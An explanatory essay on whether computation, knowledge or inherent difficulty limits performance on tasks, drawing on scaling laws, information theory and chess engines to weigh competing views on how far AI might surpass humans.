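# What limits performance on a task: computation, knowledge or inherent difficulty, and what follows for AI progress

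## What can limit performance on a task?

How well a person or machine does a task depends on how much computation they use, what they know, and how much the outcome depends on chance. More computation or knowledge often can't make up for limits in the other factors. A faster computer plays better chess, but it can't give a doctor the result of a blood test that nobody has taken.

The distinction matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because *compute*, the number of calculations used to train or run an AI system, is growing much faster than the other inputs. Language models learn to write by predicting the next piece of a text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the compute used for the main stage of their training grows fourfold a year, while the stock of text on the web grows by about 3% a year. If compute is what limits performance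 on most tasks, AI systems should overtake people on those tasks and keep improving. If something else limits performance, extra compute will help little until that other limit changes.

*Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, a 2023 essay from Understanding AI, argues that computing power moves freely from one task to another but knowledge does not, so being an expert on French novels brings someone no closer to designing a rocket. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggests asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much better a result would be if whoever did the task were smarter. Amodei compares this to an air force that has run out of planes and gains little from another pilot. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) applies similar thinking to forecasts. A 2016 table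 of what AI could do included none of the abilities that stood out by 2025, such as programming and answering questions. Erdil therefore prefers to estimate the compute, data and algorithms a task demands rather than extrapolate from what current systems can do.

### Three small tasks

A task is *computation-limited* if the solver already has the needed information and more or better calculation would improve the result. One example is finding the two primes whose product is a given number several hundred digits long. The number determines the answer, and anyone can check a proposed pair of factors with a single multiplication, but finding the factors by known methods takes an enormous amount of calculation.

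Suppose the same person is handed a sealed envelope and asked what is inside. Some reasoning helps, because the postmark, weight and handwriting all narrow the guess, and a clever person can infer more from them than a dull one. But once those clues are used up, even years of further thought won't improve the guess. The task is *knowledge-limited*, meaning that the result cannot improve much until someone gathers new facts from the world, in this case by opening the envelope.

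Performance can also be limited by the task itself. No one, however skilled, can expect to call a fair coin correctly more than half the time, because nothing they could learn before the toss would help them predict the result. *Irreducible error* is the error that even the best possible predictor would make given the available information.

The last part of that definition matters because the border between missing knowledge and irreducible error depends on the available instruments and the deadline for the prediction. If the rules allowed a call in mid-air, a camera that tracked the coin's spin might beat even odds, and the toss would then be more like the envelope. Anyone who claims that some error is irreducible should therefore state what the predictor was allowed to know.

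### Two meanings of "inherent difficulty"

A task can seem inherently difficult because the necessary information isn't available, as with predicting a coin toss, or because the work would take too long, as with some factoring problems. Writers often use one phrase for both. For example, Amodei's list of factors that limit intelligence has an entry for "intrinsic complexity", which covers anything that even a very powerful AI could not "predict or untangle" much better than people and computers do now, presumably including chaotic systems such as the weather.

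No algorithm can predict fair coin flips better than chance, so the task has irreducible error. Factoring has *computational hardness*, which means that with every known method, the computation needed grows very fast with the size of the problem. Nobody has proved that factoring must be slow, so a better algorithm could in principle make it easy.

The two can look exactly alike from the outside. One example is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a much longer string of bits. By definition, no efficient procedure can do more than negligibly better than chance at telling a good generator's output from real coin tosses. Suppose the seed has 256 bits and the output a million. An observer with unlimited computation could try every seed, so the million bits hold only 256 bits of uncertainty for that observer. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues,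 2026) proves that nearly all of the output is as unpredictable as noise for an observer restricted to efficient procedures. (The proof describes what happens as seeds grow longer, and it assumes that such generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.) Anyone who learns the seed can predict every bit by running the generator.

So the fact that nobody can predict something does not settle why.

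### Why thinking cannot open the envelope

A theorem called the *data processing inequality* makes the point about the envelope exact. Let $X$ be the contents, $Y$ the evidence the solver holds, and $Z$ whatever the solver concludes from that evidence. If the contents can influence the conclusion only by way of the evidence, then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y),$$

where $I$ stands for mutual information, a measure of how far knowing one thing narrows down another. In words, no amount of processing makes evidence more informative about the world than it was to begin with.

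If two envelopes look the same but one contains a cheque and the other a letter, a solver has the same evidence about both. The solver will therefore reason identically and reach the same conclusion about each, and so cannot tell which contains the cheque. Adding random guesses to the reasoning doesn't help, because the guesses are also unrelated to the contents.

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply the inequality to AI models that train on their own output. Without an outside signal, each round of training can at best preserve the information the model already has about the task. In one case from their own work, they had a model infer a user's requirements and judge whether replies met them, then repeatedly trained it on its own verdicts. The replies stayed the same, but the model accepted fewer each round until it rejected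 nearly all of them. The inequality alone would have allowed the model to stay as accurate as it was, but performance declined because errors accumulated with no outside signal to correct them.

An outside signal changes the sum. If $S$ is some new observation, the most the solver can now know about the contents is

$$I(X;Y,S) = I(X;Y) + I(X;S\mid Y).$$

The added term is the information $S$ provides about $X$ beyond what $Y$ provided. It reaches its maximum if $S$ comes from opening the envelope, and is zero if $S$ comes from looking at the postmark again.

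### What calculation adds all the same

Taken too literally, the inequality implies that a mathematical proof adds nothing, since the axioms already fix the theorems, just as the digits of a long number already fix its factors. Finzi and colleagues raise the same puzzle about AlphaZero, a program that started from the rules of chess and a short learning algorithm. It became better than any human through *self-play*, training in which a system produces its own data by playing against itself. By the classical measures of information, this training added hardly any information, which is odd given how much AlphaZero's play improved.

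Finzi and colleagues argue that the classical measures assume an observer with unlimited computation, for whom every consequence of a known fact is already obvious. Since real observers have limited computation, Finzi and colleagues set a compute budget and look for the program within it that describes the data most briefly, counting both the program's length and the information needed to specify what it fails to predict. The length of the best program is the data's *epiplexity*, the structure that an observer with that budget can learn. What the program fails to predict looks like noise to that observer. A larger budget usually turns some of the apparent noise into structure.

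They tested the idea on rows of on-off cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. The team ran three such rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. The models mastered rule 15 quickly. On rule 30 they made no progress. On rule 54 they improved slowly for as long as they got more compute, and they picked up a good deal of structure on the way. In all three cases the starting row and a very short rule determine the answer completely, so there was no irreducible error anywhere, only differences in what a limited learner could work out. (An ordinary program can step through 48 updates of rule 30 in an instant. The models failed partly because they had to jump straight to the end.)

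In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) are far more sceptical about AI systems that improve themselves, but they agree that the inequality limits what evidence can reveal about the outside world. They also agree that, with finite resources, a learner's method determines how much of that it learns.

This also resolves an apparent conflict over *verifiers*, which are quick and reliable checks on whether an answer is right, such as a program that checks proofs. Li and colleagues count a verifier as an outside source of information. A proof checker gives a limited reasoner conclusions it had not reached, but it would give an unlimited reasoner nothing new, since the axioms already imply every verdict. No checker can tell either reasoner what is in the envelope unless someone has looked inside.

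### The limits as terms in a formula

Researchers have measured several limits separately in language models. A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its *loss* is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. Lower is better, and a loss of zero would mean the model gave every correct token a probability of 1. The best possible loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.69, for predicting flips of a fair coin, and $\ln 6$, about 1.79, for predicting rolls of a fair die.

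Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the results with what researchers call a *scaling law*:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

- $L$ is the loss after training.
- $N$ is the model's size, counted in parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.
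- $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text.
- $E$ is the irreducible loss, which Hoffmann and colleagues identify with the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that remains for an ideal predictor.
- $A$, $B$, $a$ and $b$ are constants that come from the fit. They set how large the penalties for small size and scarce data are and how fast those penalties shrink.

Compute has no separate term because it depends on the other two inputs, model size and the amount of training text. Training takes roughly $6ND$ calculations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can use it to train a larger model or to train on more text.

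The team used the law to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later re-estimated the constants as $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $a = 0.3478$, $B = 2085.43$ and $b = 0.3658$. The formula gives the following results for Chinchilla and for Gopher, an earlier model trained with about the same compute.

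| Case | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher: 280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 0.0503 | 0.1321 | 1.9996 |
| Chinchilla: 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 |
| Unlimited size, Chinchilla's text | 0 | 0.0752 | 1.8924 |
| Unlimited size and unlimited text | 0 | 0 | 1.8172 |

If $N$ goes to infinity, the size penalty vanishes, but the loss stops at about 1.892 because the model has still been trained on only 1.4 trillion tokens. If $D$ also goes to infinity, a loss of 1.817 remains, so predicting a token is on average slightly harder than predicting the roll of a die.

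The fitted constants depend on the fitting procedure and on the text and models used. Besiroglu and colleagues, who had to recover the data from the colours of dots in a published chart, found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. It had also produced error margins so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. The correction raised $E$ from 1.69 to 1.82, a shift larger than either of Chinchilla's penalties. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, used different text and much smaller models and estimated $E$ at 1.35, with a plausible range from 1.0 to 1.6. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the best-known rule of thumb from this work, about 20 tokens of text per parameter, minimises training loss for a fixed training budget, and that developers often go far past it to get a small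 model that is cheap to run.

The form has lasted better, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) still describes the Chinchilla method of fitting as widely used. But Bryant notes in *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) that the form cannot represent overfitting, where a model memorises its training text and gets worse on new text, and that it treats a token seen twice as two different tokens. In most of the comparisons in *Skaling* (2026), a law in which size and data interact predicts new results more accurately than one that adds separate penalties for each, so the penalties are not fully independent.

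$D$ counts tokens, not how much knowledge they contain. Understanding AI gives the example of a physics student who reaches the frontier of the field after 20 textbooks and would gain little from the next 180, which mostly repeat the first 20. The fitted $E$ can also mix both kinds of inherent difficulty. If a document prints a long product and then its prime factors, the product determines the factors, but they look random to any model that cannot factor it.

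### Finding the limit that binds

The formula suggests that we can find what limits performance on tasks in general by changing one input, holding the others fixed, and seeing whether performance changes. If the three solvers had a thousand times more computation, only the one with the factoring problem would do better. The one with the envelope would succeed if each solver could make one more observation of the world.

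If new facts help a solver finish a task, that doesn't show that facts were missing, because facts can substitute for calculation. Telling the first solver one of the prime factors, for example, would also finish that task. It is better evidence that facts were missing if a large increase in calculation doesn't help, although the increase may have been too small for a hard problem.

Another experiment by Finzi and colleagues shows all of the limits in one task. A language model had to predict the result of four steps of rule 30 on a row of 32 cells, but the researchers hid the first few cells of the starting row. More compute brought the loss down to exactly one bit for every hidden cell, but no lower. The compute needed to reach that level grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as if the model were trying every combination. The remaining loss is irreducible error for a predictor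 that cannot see the hidden cells, and the exponential growth in compute is computational hardness. Both disappear if the model is shown those cells, because both came from missing knowledge.

Kim and colleagues ran the test on ordinary text, fixing the data at 200 million tokens and letting compute grow. At first, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, but the limited data was not the only reason. When they strengthened a standard safeguard against overfitting to as much as thirty times its usual setting, the loss fell steadily with model size towards an estimated floor of 3.43. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained smaller models lowered the floor to 3.34, and better settings lowered it to 3.27. An average of just three models had a lower loss than the one projected for a single model of infinite size.

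None of this required any new tokens. Both plateaus were limits of the method. This makes it hard to infer a task's limit from a levelling curve, for machines or people. When performance stops improving, the current approach has reached its limit, but the task itself may allow much better performance.

The main limit can also change as performance on a task improves. At Chinchilla's size, the formula predicts almost the same gain from doubling the parameters (0.017) as from doubling the text (0.017). For a model ten times larger, doubling the parameters again gains only 0.008, while doubling the text still gains 0.017, so text is now the main limit. Qin and colleagues distinguish regimes in which compute, data or model size limits a training run. Using extra compute to repeat or paraphrase existing text can partly replace new text, but in their experiments the benefit levelled off, and it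 did so sooner for larger models. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, find that past some point further repetition does harm. At the growth rates that Kim and colleagues cite, compute grows by a factor of about a thousand in five years and web text by a factor of less than 1.2, which moves training steadily towards the data limit.

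Limits can also loosen over time. Amodei's example is particle physics, where theorists have plenty of ideas but too few measurements to choose between them. Greater intelligence would not help them choose much better, but it might get a bigger accelerator built sooner. The physicists lack data on a scale of months, but over decades they are also limited partly by the engineering skill needed to collect it, and some of that skill depends on computation.

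## Is the rest of the world like chess?

Chess is the standard example of a computation-limited task. The board and the rules give a player all the information there is, so better algorithms and more compute keep producing better play. IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. By 2023, as the journalist Timothy B. Lee notes in Understanding AI, the program Stockfish had a rating of 3545, while Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, had 2839. On the Elo scale that chess players use, someone who is $d$ points ahead should take a share of about

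$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

of the points in a match. A lead of 706 gives Stockfish 98%. (Programs and people mostly earn their ratings in separate competitions, so the figure is rough.)

If most tasks resemble chess, machines that match human performance will soon far exceed it. The main dispute is whether most tasks do resemble chess.

### Bostrom's extrapolation

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) compared AI progress to a train journey on which human ability is one stop among many, and wrote that the train "might not pause or even decelerate at Humanville Station". He also reported a survey that asked experts how long machines would take to go from matching people in most professions to superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond any human's. They gave a 10% chance that it would happen within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. Bostrom thought a fast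 transition was more likely than they did.

Bostrom uses chess more cautiously than critics suggest when they describe this as an argument from chess, as they often do. He calls machines' success at chess a lesser triumph than people had expected, because a special-purpose algorithm on a fast processor was enough, and such a program can do nothing else. He then finds it "tempting to speculate" that general reasoning might also need only some surprisingly simple algorithm. That is a guess about how hard it is to reach the human level, and it doesn't explain why machines would go past it.

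In his 2015 talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom gave a physical reason for expecting machines to surpass human intelligence. A neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second, while a transistor switches at least a billion times, or five million times as often. Nerve signals travel at 100 metres a second at most, and signals in computers can approach the speed of light. A computer can also fill a warehouse, while a brain has to fit inside a skull. One firing of a neuron does more work than one switch of a transistor, so comparing their rates overstates the machine's advantage, but Bostrom's argument requires only that machines have a much higher limit on information processing than brains.

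From that argument, Bostrom concludes that machines will outdo people wherever more processing improves the result. To conclude that they will outdo people at nearly everything, he also has to assume that most tasks are of this kind. He supports this assumption with an argument from evolution. Only about 250,000 generations separate humans from the ancestor they share with Kanzi, an ape who learned 200 symbols, so the differences between the two brains must be fairly simple. Yet those differences allowed our lineage to go from using broken branches to building intercontinental missiles. If small changes to a brain made that much difference, Bostrom reasons, further changes to whatever does the thinking could also bring enormous gains.

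### Lee's reply: most work depends on knowledge

Lee thinks chess has misled people. As a student he helped write a chess program that listed every possible sequence of four moves and scored the resulting positions by counting pieces. It then worked backwards, assuming each side would choose its best move. This works because a chess program has complete information about the board and the rules fix what every move does. A general planning a battle has neither advantage, and Lee thinks the same is true of most important work, such as inventing a technology or running an organisation. For these tasks, he argues, knowledge matters at least as much as computing power.

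Lee gives the example of a physics student who gains little from another 180 textbooks after the first 20. He borrows two terms from psychology, *fluid intelligence* for the capacity to learn and to solve new problems, and *crystallised intelligence* for the skill acquired through learning. Language models learn like a student with very low fluid intelligence, who needs thousands of documents to grasp a topic. Lee expects later models to need far fewer, which might end the shortage of training text. But this would only bring them to the frontier of human knowledge sooner, and he suspects that they would level off around there on many tasks.

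The example of the student shows that nobody can get beyond what people already know by reading alone. But she might still get beyond it by reasoning, wherever known facts have consequences that nobody has worked out. In 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra, as the economics writer Noah Smith notes in Noahpinion. The disproof required no new observations of the world. So Lee's plateau should appear only on tasks where the next step requires facts that nobody has gathered yet.

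Lee also doubts that one AI will come to dominate, because he thinks computing power is fungible (usable for any task) and knowledge is not. If computing power were the main ingredient of intelligence, the owner of the smartest AI could earn the most, buy the most chips and pull further ahead until one system dominated. Since he thinks knowledge matters more, he expects rocket companies (or their partners) to build the best AI for rockets, and chip companies the best AI for chips. Armed forces know a great deal about weapons and are unlikely to share that knowledge with a rogue machine.

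Lee compares the opposing view to central planning. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that planners would fail however clever they were, because the knowledge they needed was scattered among millions of people. Lee thinks that much valuable knowledge is still scattered, in people's heads and in private databases, and that power will therefore stay dispersed. He accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at almost every cognitive task, but he rejects the idea that a single system will do it all, and fast enough to take over the world.

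This argument has a gap because a single system can have knowledge of many subjects, even if knowing one is no help with another. A person needs years to master each subject, but a developer can train a model on thousands of them and then make as many copies as the hardware allows. So the case for dispersed power depends less on knowledge being specialised than on its owners being able to keep it to themselves.

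Sometimes they can. Smith's example is Zeiss, the German company that makes mirrors for the most advanced chipmaking machines. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. Smith thinks rivals cannot steal the method because it consists of countless small tricks spread among the employees, many of whom could not explain what they do. This is *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people use but have not written down.

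Smith suggests that AI could collect such knowledge from sensors and smart glasses and spread it quickly to other firms, but he gives no example of this happening. If know-how became easy to copy, lagging firms would catch up with leading ones and competition would increase, which would do little to support the idea of a single dominant AI. Lee could therefore be wrong about how knowledge moves and still be right that power stays dispersed.

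### What other games show

Lee's contrast between chess and the world combines several differences. Bostrom's survey of game-playing programs, as they stood in 2014, helps to separate them.

| Game | Main difference from chess | Best programs by 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers, Othello | None that matters here | Better than any human |
| Backgammon | Dice | Better than any human |
| Scrabble | Hidden tiles and luck | Better than any human |
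| *Jeopardy!* | General knowledge | Better than any human |
| Bridge | Hidden cards | Equal to the best humans |
| Poker (full table) | Hidden cards and bluffing | Slightly below the best humans |
| Go | Many more possible moves | Very strong amateur |

Bostrom thought that a program might beat the Go champion in about a decade. One beat a leading professional two years later.

So neither luck nor hidden information kept people ahead of machines for long. A machine also beat the champions of *Jeopardy!*, a television quiz that tests general knowledge, because the answers were already in written sources that it could store. In all these games, a move or an answer can be judged quickly and with certainty, so a program can practise against a reliable verifier with almost no effort. Most of the work that Lee has in mind can't be judged this way, and that seems to matter more than whether any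 information is hidden.

A reader replied to Lee's essay, pointing out that his own program had relied on knowledge. It counted a queen as 9 points and a rook as 5, values that aren't in the rules of chess. People had learned them over thousands of games, and programmers copied them in. AlphaZero later learned to judge positions by playing against itself. The reply is correct, so "computation or knowledge" is too simple a choice even for chess. But AlphaZero could turn compute into knowledge only because it could use the rules to determine who had won each practice game. A company, by contrast, has to make its product and try to sell it to find out whether customers will buy it.

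The reader also argued that physics is a set of fairly simple rules too, so the world is like a chess game with far more moves. This overlooks the other difference Lee pointed out, that a chess player knows the exact position while nobody knows the exact state of the world.

### Are people held back by their brains?

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that human ability is not a fixed point on a scale, because it is "not constrained by biology". They focus on power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that knowledge and tools have enormously increased human power, while human bodies and brains have hardly changed. They consider AI another such tool, and therefore see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people working with its help.

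Bostrom looks at the same history and stresses the brain. Both views are partly right. A good library would not make Kanzi the bonobo a physicist, but a human physicist needed one too. The growth of human power since the Stone Age shows that people could do more with their brains once they had better tools, but it doesn't show that brains set no limit.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge one notable human limit, speed. They think it explains why computers beat people at chess, and why a person paired with a chess program can hardly improve on the program's advice. But they hold that few real tasks require fast reactions or long chains of rapid calculation. For those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools to handle the fast part and stay in charge of the whole task.

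In many other fields, they argue, irreducible error is high and people are already close to it. They make two predictions on that basis:

- AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)". They have in mind particularly teams of people, and especially teams with simple automated tools.
- The same will hold for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

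The mention of self-interest excludes much existing evidence. In the tests of persuasion that they criticise, agreeing either cost people nothing or cost them a £20 bonus that went to charity, which people often give to anyway. They also make an allowance, without saying how large, for two human weaknesses that they consider minor: limited patience in persuasion and poor calibration in forecasting. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.

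They later explained in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they think irreducible error can change over time. Better polling makes elections more predictable, and training helps people make use of the polls. They claim that huge amounts of calculation help little in forecasting, unlike in chess, so a trained team with simple tools can extract nearly all the useful information from the available data.

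This allows a serious test only if the tools stay simple. A team that may consult the best AI can always copy its answer, so it can always do at least as well as the AI. This is also true in chess, where machines are clearly far ahead of humans.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to place the limit at the human level. It argues that an observer in 1980 might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock then identified *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records of accurate forecasts, and teams of superforecasters and better ways to combine their answers further improved accuracy. Anyone who had said at an earlier stage that forecasters had reached the limit would have been wrong.

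They add an argument from evolution. Natural selection on the African savanna did not favor the best possible Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a forecaster's probabilities and what happened, so it would be a coincidence if human brains had stopped exactly at the limit of forecasting accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that this misses their point, because they credit the ability to forecast to training and tools, and nobody thinks a time traveller from the savanna could predict an election. That is fair, but if ability depends on training and tools, and these keep improving, it is harder to explain why the teams of 2025 in particular should be near the limit.

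People can also be far from the best possible performance on a task where much of the error is irreducible. The dice in backgammon limit how often even a perfect player can win, yet the best humans fell well short of the programs. The AI Futures Project concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor chose a good example, and that forecasting is more likely than most fields to be near its maximum.

### Chollet's upper bound

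François Chollet, who designs tests of machine intelligence, makes a more general claim. In posts from March 2026 that Smith quotes, he calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", meaning that there is a limit to how high it can go. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, rather than making a tower taller as people imagine, because a ball that is nearly round can't get much rounder. He thinks smart people are close to that limit but not at it. Machines will also have greater speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but he believes that people can mostly get these advantages from external tools.

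A year earlier, Smith had similarly guessed that AI would get better at mathematics than Terence Tao, widely considered the greatest living mathematician, but might never be much better than a thoughtful person at choosing where to have lunch.

Alex Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, explains that the ratio measures how efficiently a system turns experience into models that work in new situations. This is close to *sample efficiency*, or how little data a learner needs to acquire a skill. A limit on this efficiency does not limit how much a system can learn in total, because a machine no more efficient than a person could learn from a thousand times as much experience. So Chollet's conclusion depends heavily on his remark that tools can make up for speed and memory.

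Towell disputes that. A notebook can store 500 variables, but the person reading it can consider only about seven at once. Seven variables form 21 pairs and 500 form 124,750, before counting interactions among three or more. Towell's example is predicting a protein's shape, which depends on many parts of the molecule affecting one another at once. Scientists worked on it for decades with supercomputers before AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, made the breakthrough. Towell hasn't shown that the seven-item limit held them back. Still, decades of effort with conventional tools are a fairly good test of whether such tools are enough, and in this case they weren't. Chollet could count AlphaFold as one more external tool, but then we could no longer infer much from his claim about what AI can add.

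Towell also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every possible problem. But the theorem averages over all conceivable problems, most of which have no pattern to find, so by itself it can't show that people are poor at any real one. The argument rests on the protein example, which shows that people can be close to the best possible performance on one kind of task and far from it on another.

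A small distance from perfection can also matter a great deal. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten measures the human shortfall in chess by the handicap a program can give. When programs first beat the champion, a one-pawn handicap was enough to put people back in front. Now it takes about 2.4 pawns, so the best human play is at least that far from perfect. A gap of a few pawns decides nearly every game, though it may sound as minor as the last bit of polish on Chollet's ball. A slight edge could matter just as much in a contest such as a war or a financial market, while a slightly better choice of restaurant would hardly be noticeable.

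### Observations that would settle the disagreements

Some of the dispute is about definitions, such as whether an AI's work should count as the ability of the people who use it, or whether speed and memory are part of intelligence. No experiment can settle these questions, but other disagreements are empirical.

Bostrom and Lee disagree about what happens after machines match the best people. Researchers could test this by tracking performance on many unrelated tasks past that point as compute grows. If performance levelled off near the human level on most of them, under several training methods, Lee would have the better case. A single plateau would prove little, because a model trained to imitate human writing may have run out of better examples.

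A different comparison would test Lee's claim about dispersed power. Researchers could compare a general-purpose model with a rocket company's own system on the company's problems, first without giving the model the company's private records and then with them. If the records made little difference to the model's performance, scattered knowledge would be a weak barrier to a single dominant AI. A large difference would support Lee's claim for as long as companies could keep such records private.

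Forecasting is the easiest case to test because the outcomes eventually become known. AI systems and trained teams with simple tools should forecast the same questions on the same day from the same information, and the comparison should continue after the machines match the teams. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), Alexander judged the best machines and the best people too close to tell apart. He expected to have a good idea of the outcome within a year and a decisive answer within two. A month later, he gave about a 70% chance that machines would go far beyond people.

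Alexander also thinks that a plateau in AI forecasting at the top human level would make Narayanan and Kapoor more credible about persuasion and research. Daniel Reeves, in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, objects that this gives them too much credit even if they are right about forecasting. Reeves has the stronger position, because a plateau would show how predictable elections and wars are from public information, which has little bearing on how well anyone can design a protein.

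A good test of persuasion would have to ask people to give up something they care about, and compare the machine with trained human persuaders who have equal time and knowledge of the person. Researchers can't ethically talk volunteers into ruining themselves, so the stakes will stay modest. An experiment could therefore show that machines are better at getting people to give up small sums, but it couldn't rule out a larger advantage at higher stakes.

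## What happens when computation is the only thing missing?

The rules of chess and the position on the board determine the best move, so a program only has to work it out. No computer can do this completely, because there are far too many possible games. Games like chess therefore show how much extra computation helps a player who lacks nothing else. Mathematics offers a similar test on problems that matter more to people.

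### How a program searches a game

The basic method is *game-tree search*, which Lee's student program used when it looked four moves ahead, scored the resulting positions and worked backwards. A typical chess position offers about 30 legal moves, so each extra turn multiplies the work by about 30. Looking four turns ahead means scoring about 810,000 positions, and looking six turns ahead means scoring about 729 million.

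Chess programs can skip many of these positions. Suppose a program playing White has found one move that keeps the game level and is now considering another. If the first reply it examines wins a rook for Black, the program can reject the second move without examining any other reply, because that reply already makes the second move worse than the first. *Alpha-beta pruning*, as this is called, cuts the 810,000 positions to about 1,800 if the program happens to examine the best moves first. It roughly doubles how far ahead a program can look, but every further turn still multiplies the work.

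### Learning from practice games

A program can also improve by scoring positions better. AlphaZero learned to do this through self-play, in a cycle of four steps:

1. A neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each legal move, along with a prediction of who will win.
2. A search uses those outputs to decide which lines to examine. It usually ends up with better move preferences than the network had alone.
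3. The program plays both sides this way until the game ends, and the rules determine the result.
4. Training shifts the network's probabilities towards the search's preferences, and its predictions towards the actual results.

The improved network then guides a better search, which produces better games to learn from. DeepMind reported in 2018 that AlphaZero had played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, on thousands of specialised chips. It then beat Stockfish while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second.

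Exact rules made this possible. They let a computer generate as many real chess games as it has time to play, and they act as a perfect verifier because they determine who won. A self-driving car can't practise like this from a rule book alone, since no rule fixes what other drivers will do. In self-play, the opponent also improves exactly as fast as the learner, so the practice never becomes too easy.

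### What ten times the compute bought

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) compared decades of performance records from five fields with the computing power used to achieve them. Their chess data run from 1957 to 2019.

| Field | Gain associated with ten times the compute | Variation in performance explained by compute | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
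| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather | About a third of a degree Fahrenheit less error in temperature forecasts | 73–94%, depending on how far ahead | 18–22 |
| Protein structure | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy scale | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells, after allowing for the easy sites running out | 85% | 33 |

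"Explained" has only its statistical meaning here. Compute, algorithms and experience all grew over the same decades, so a close fit between compute and performance can't fully separate their effects. Thompson and colleagues cite a study which found that a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at Kasparov's level. Software must therefore have contributed much more than the 12% of variation in chess performance that compute leaves unexplained.

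The causal claim has a reasonable defence, though. Engineers in these fields test whether more compute helps before they pay for it, for example by giving a weather forecast two hours of computing time instead of one. The designers of Deep Blue expected to gain about 200 points from each tenfold increase in their machine's speed, which is close to the later estimate. The other three fields test the claim less cleanly than the games do, because forecasters and oil companies also need measurements, and the protein result rests on only five data points.

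Stockfish's rating of 3547 in July 2021 was 665 points above the highest rating any person has reached, Carlsen's 2882 in 2014. By the Elo formula, a player 665 points behind should expect about 2% of the points, the equivalent of four draws and 96 losses in a hundred games. At 242 points for each tenfold increase, the lead is worth

$$10^{665/242} \approx 560$$

times more compute. With the Deep Blue team's figure of 200 points, it would be worth about 2,100 times more.

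Chess programs' ratings rose linearly as compute grew exponentially. Each gain of 242 points took ten times as much compute as the one before. The programs improved by an average of 38 points a year because the compute they used grew by about 38% a year, or by a factor of around a hundred million over the whole period.

Whether that is a poor return depends partly on the scale, because Elo is logarithmic. A player who gains 242 Elo points against an equal opponent goes from scoring 50% to scoring 80%, which is four times the opponent's score. Multiplying compute by $C$ multiplies the ratio between the two scores by about $C^{0.6}$. Elo rises linearly with the logarithm of compute and the ratio rises much faster, although a player's score can never exceed 100%. A claim that AI has "diminishing returns" to compute is therefore incomplete without the unit used to measure performance.

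*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that *effective compute* (compute multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms) grows about tenfold a year. It says this could produce anything from linear to exponential growth in AI's abilities.

### Where draws stop the gains

Chess ratings can't rise forever, because the best possible result against a perfect opponent is probably a draw. Most experts believe this, but nobody has proved it. Suppose a program plays 100 games against a perfect player, drawing 98 and losing two. The perfect player scores 51%, which the Elo formula converts to a rating lead of about 7 points. More compute could raise the program's rating by at most that amount.

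The top engines seem to be getting close to this. They draw so many games against each other from the normal starting position that organisers of engine tournaments choose lopsided openings to produce some wins. Stockfish was rated 3547 in 2021 and 3545 in the figure Lee quoted for 2023, although its developers had kept improving it. Rating lists from different years are not strictly comparable, so this is weak evidence of a ceiling. Engines can also give people larger handicaps than before, as Alexander described, and this progress would not be visible in drawn games between engines.

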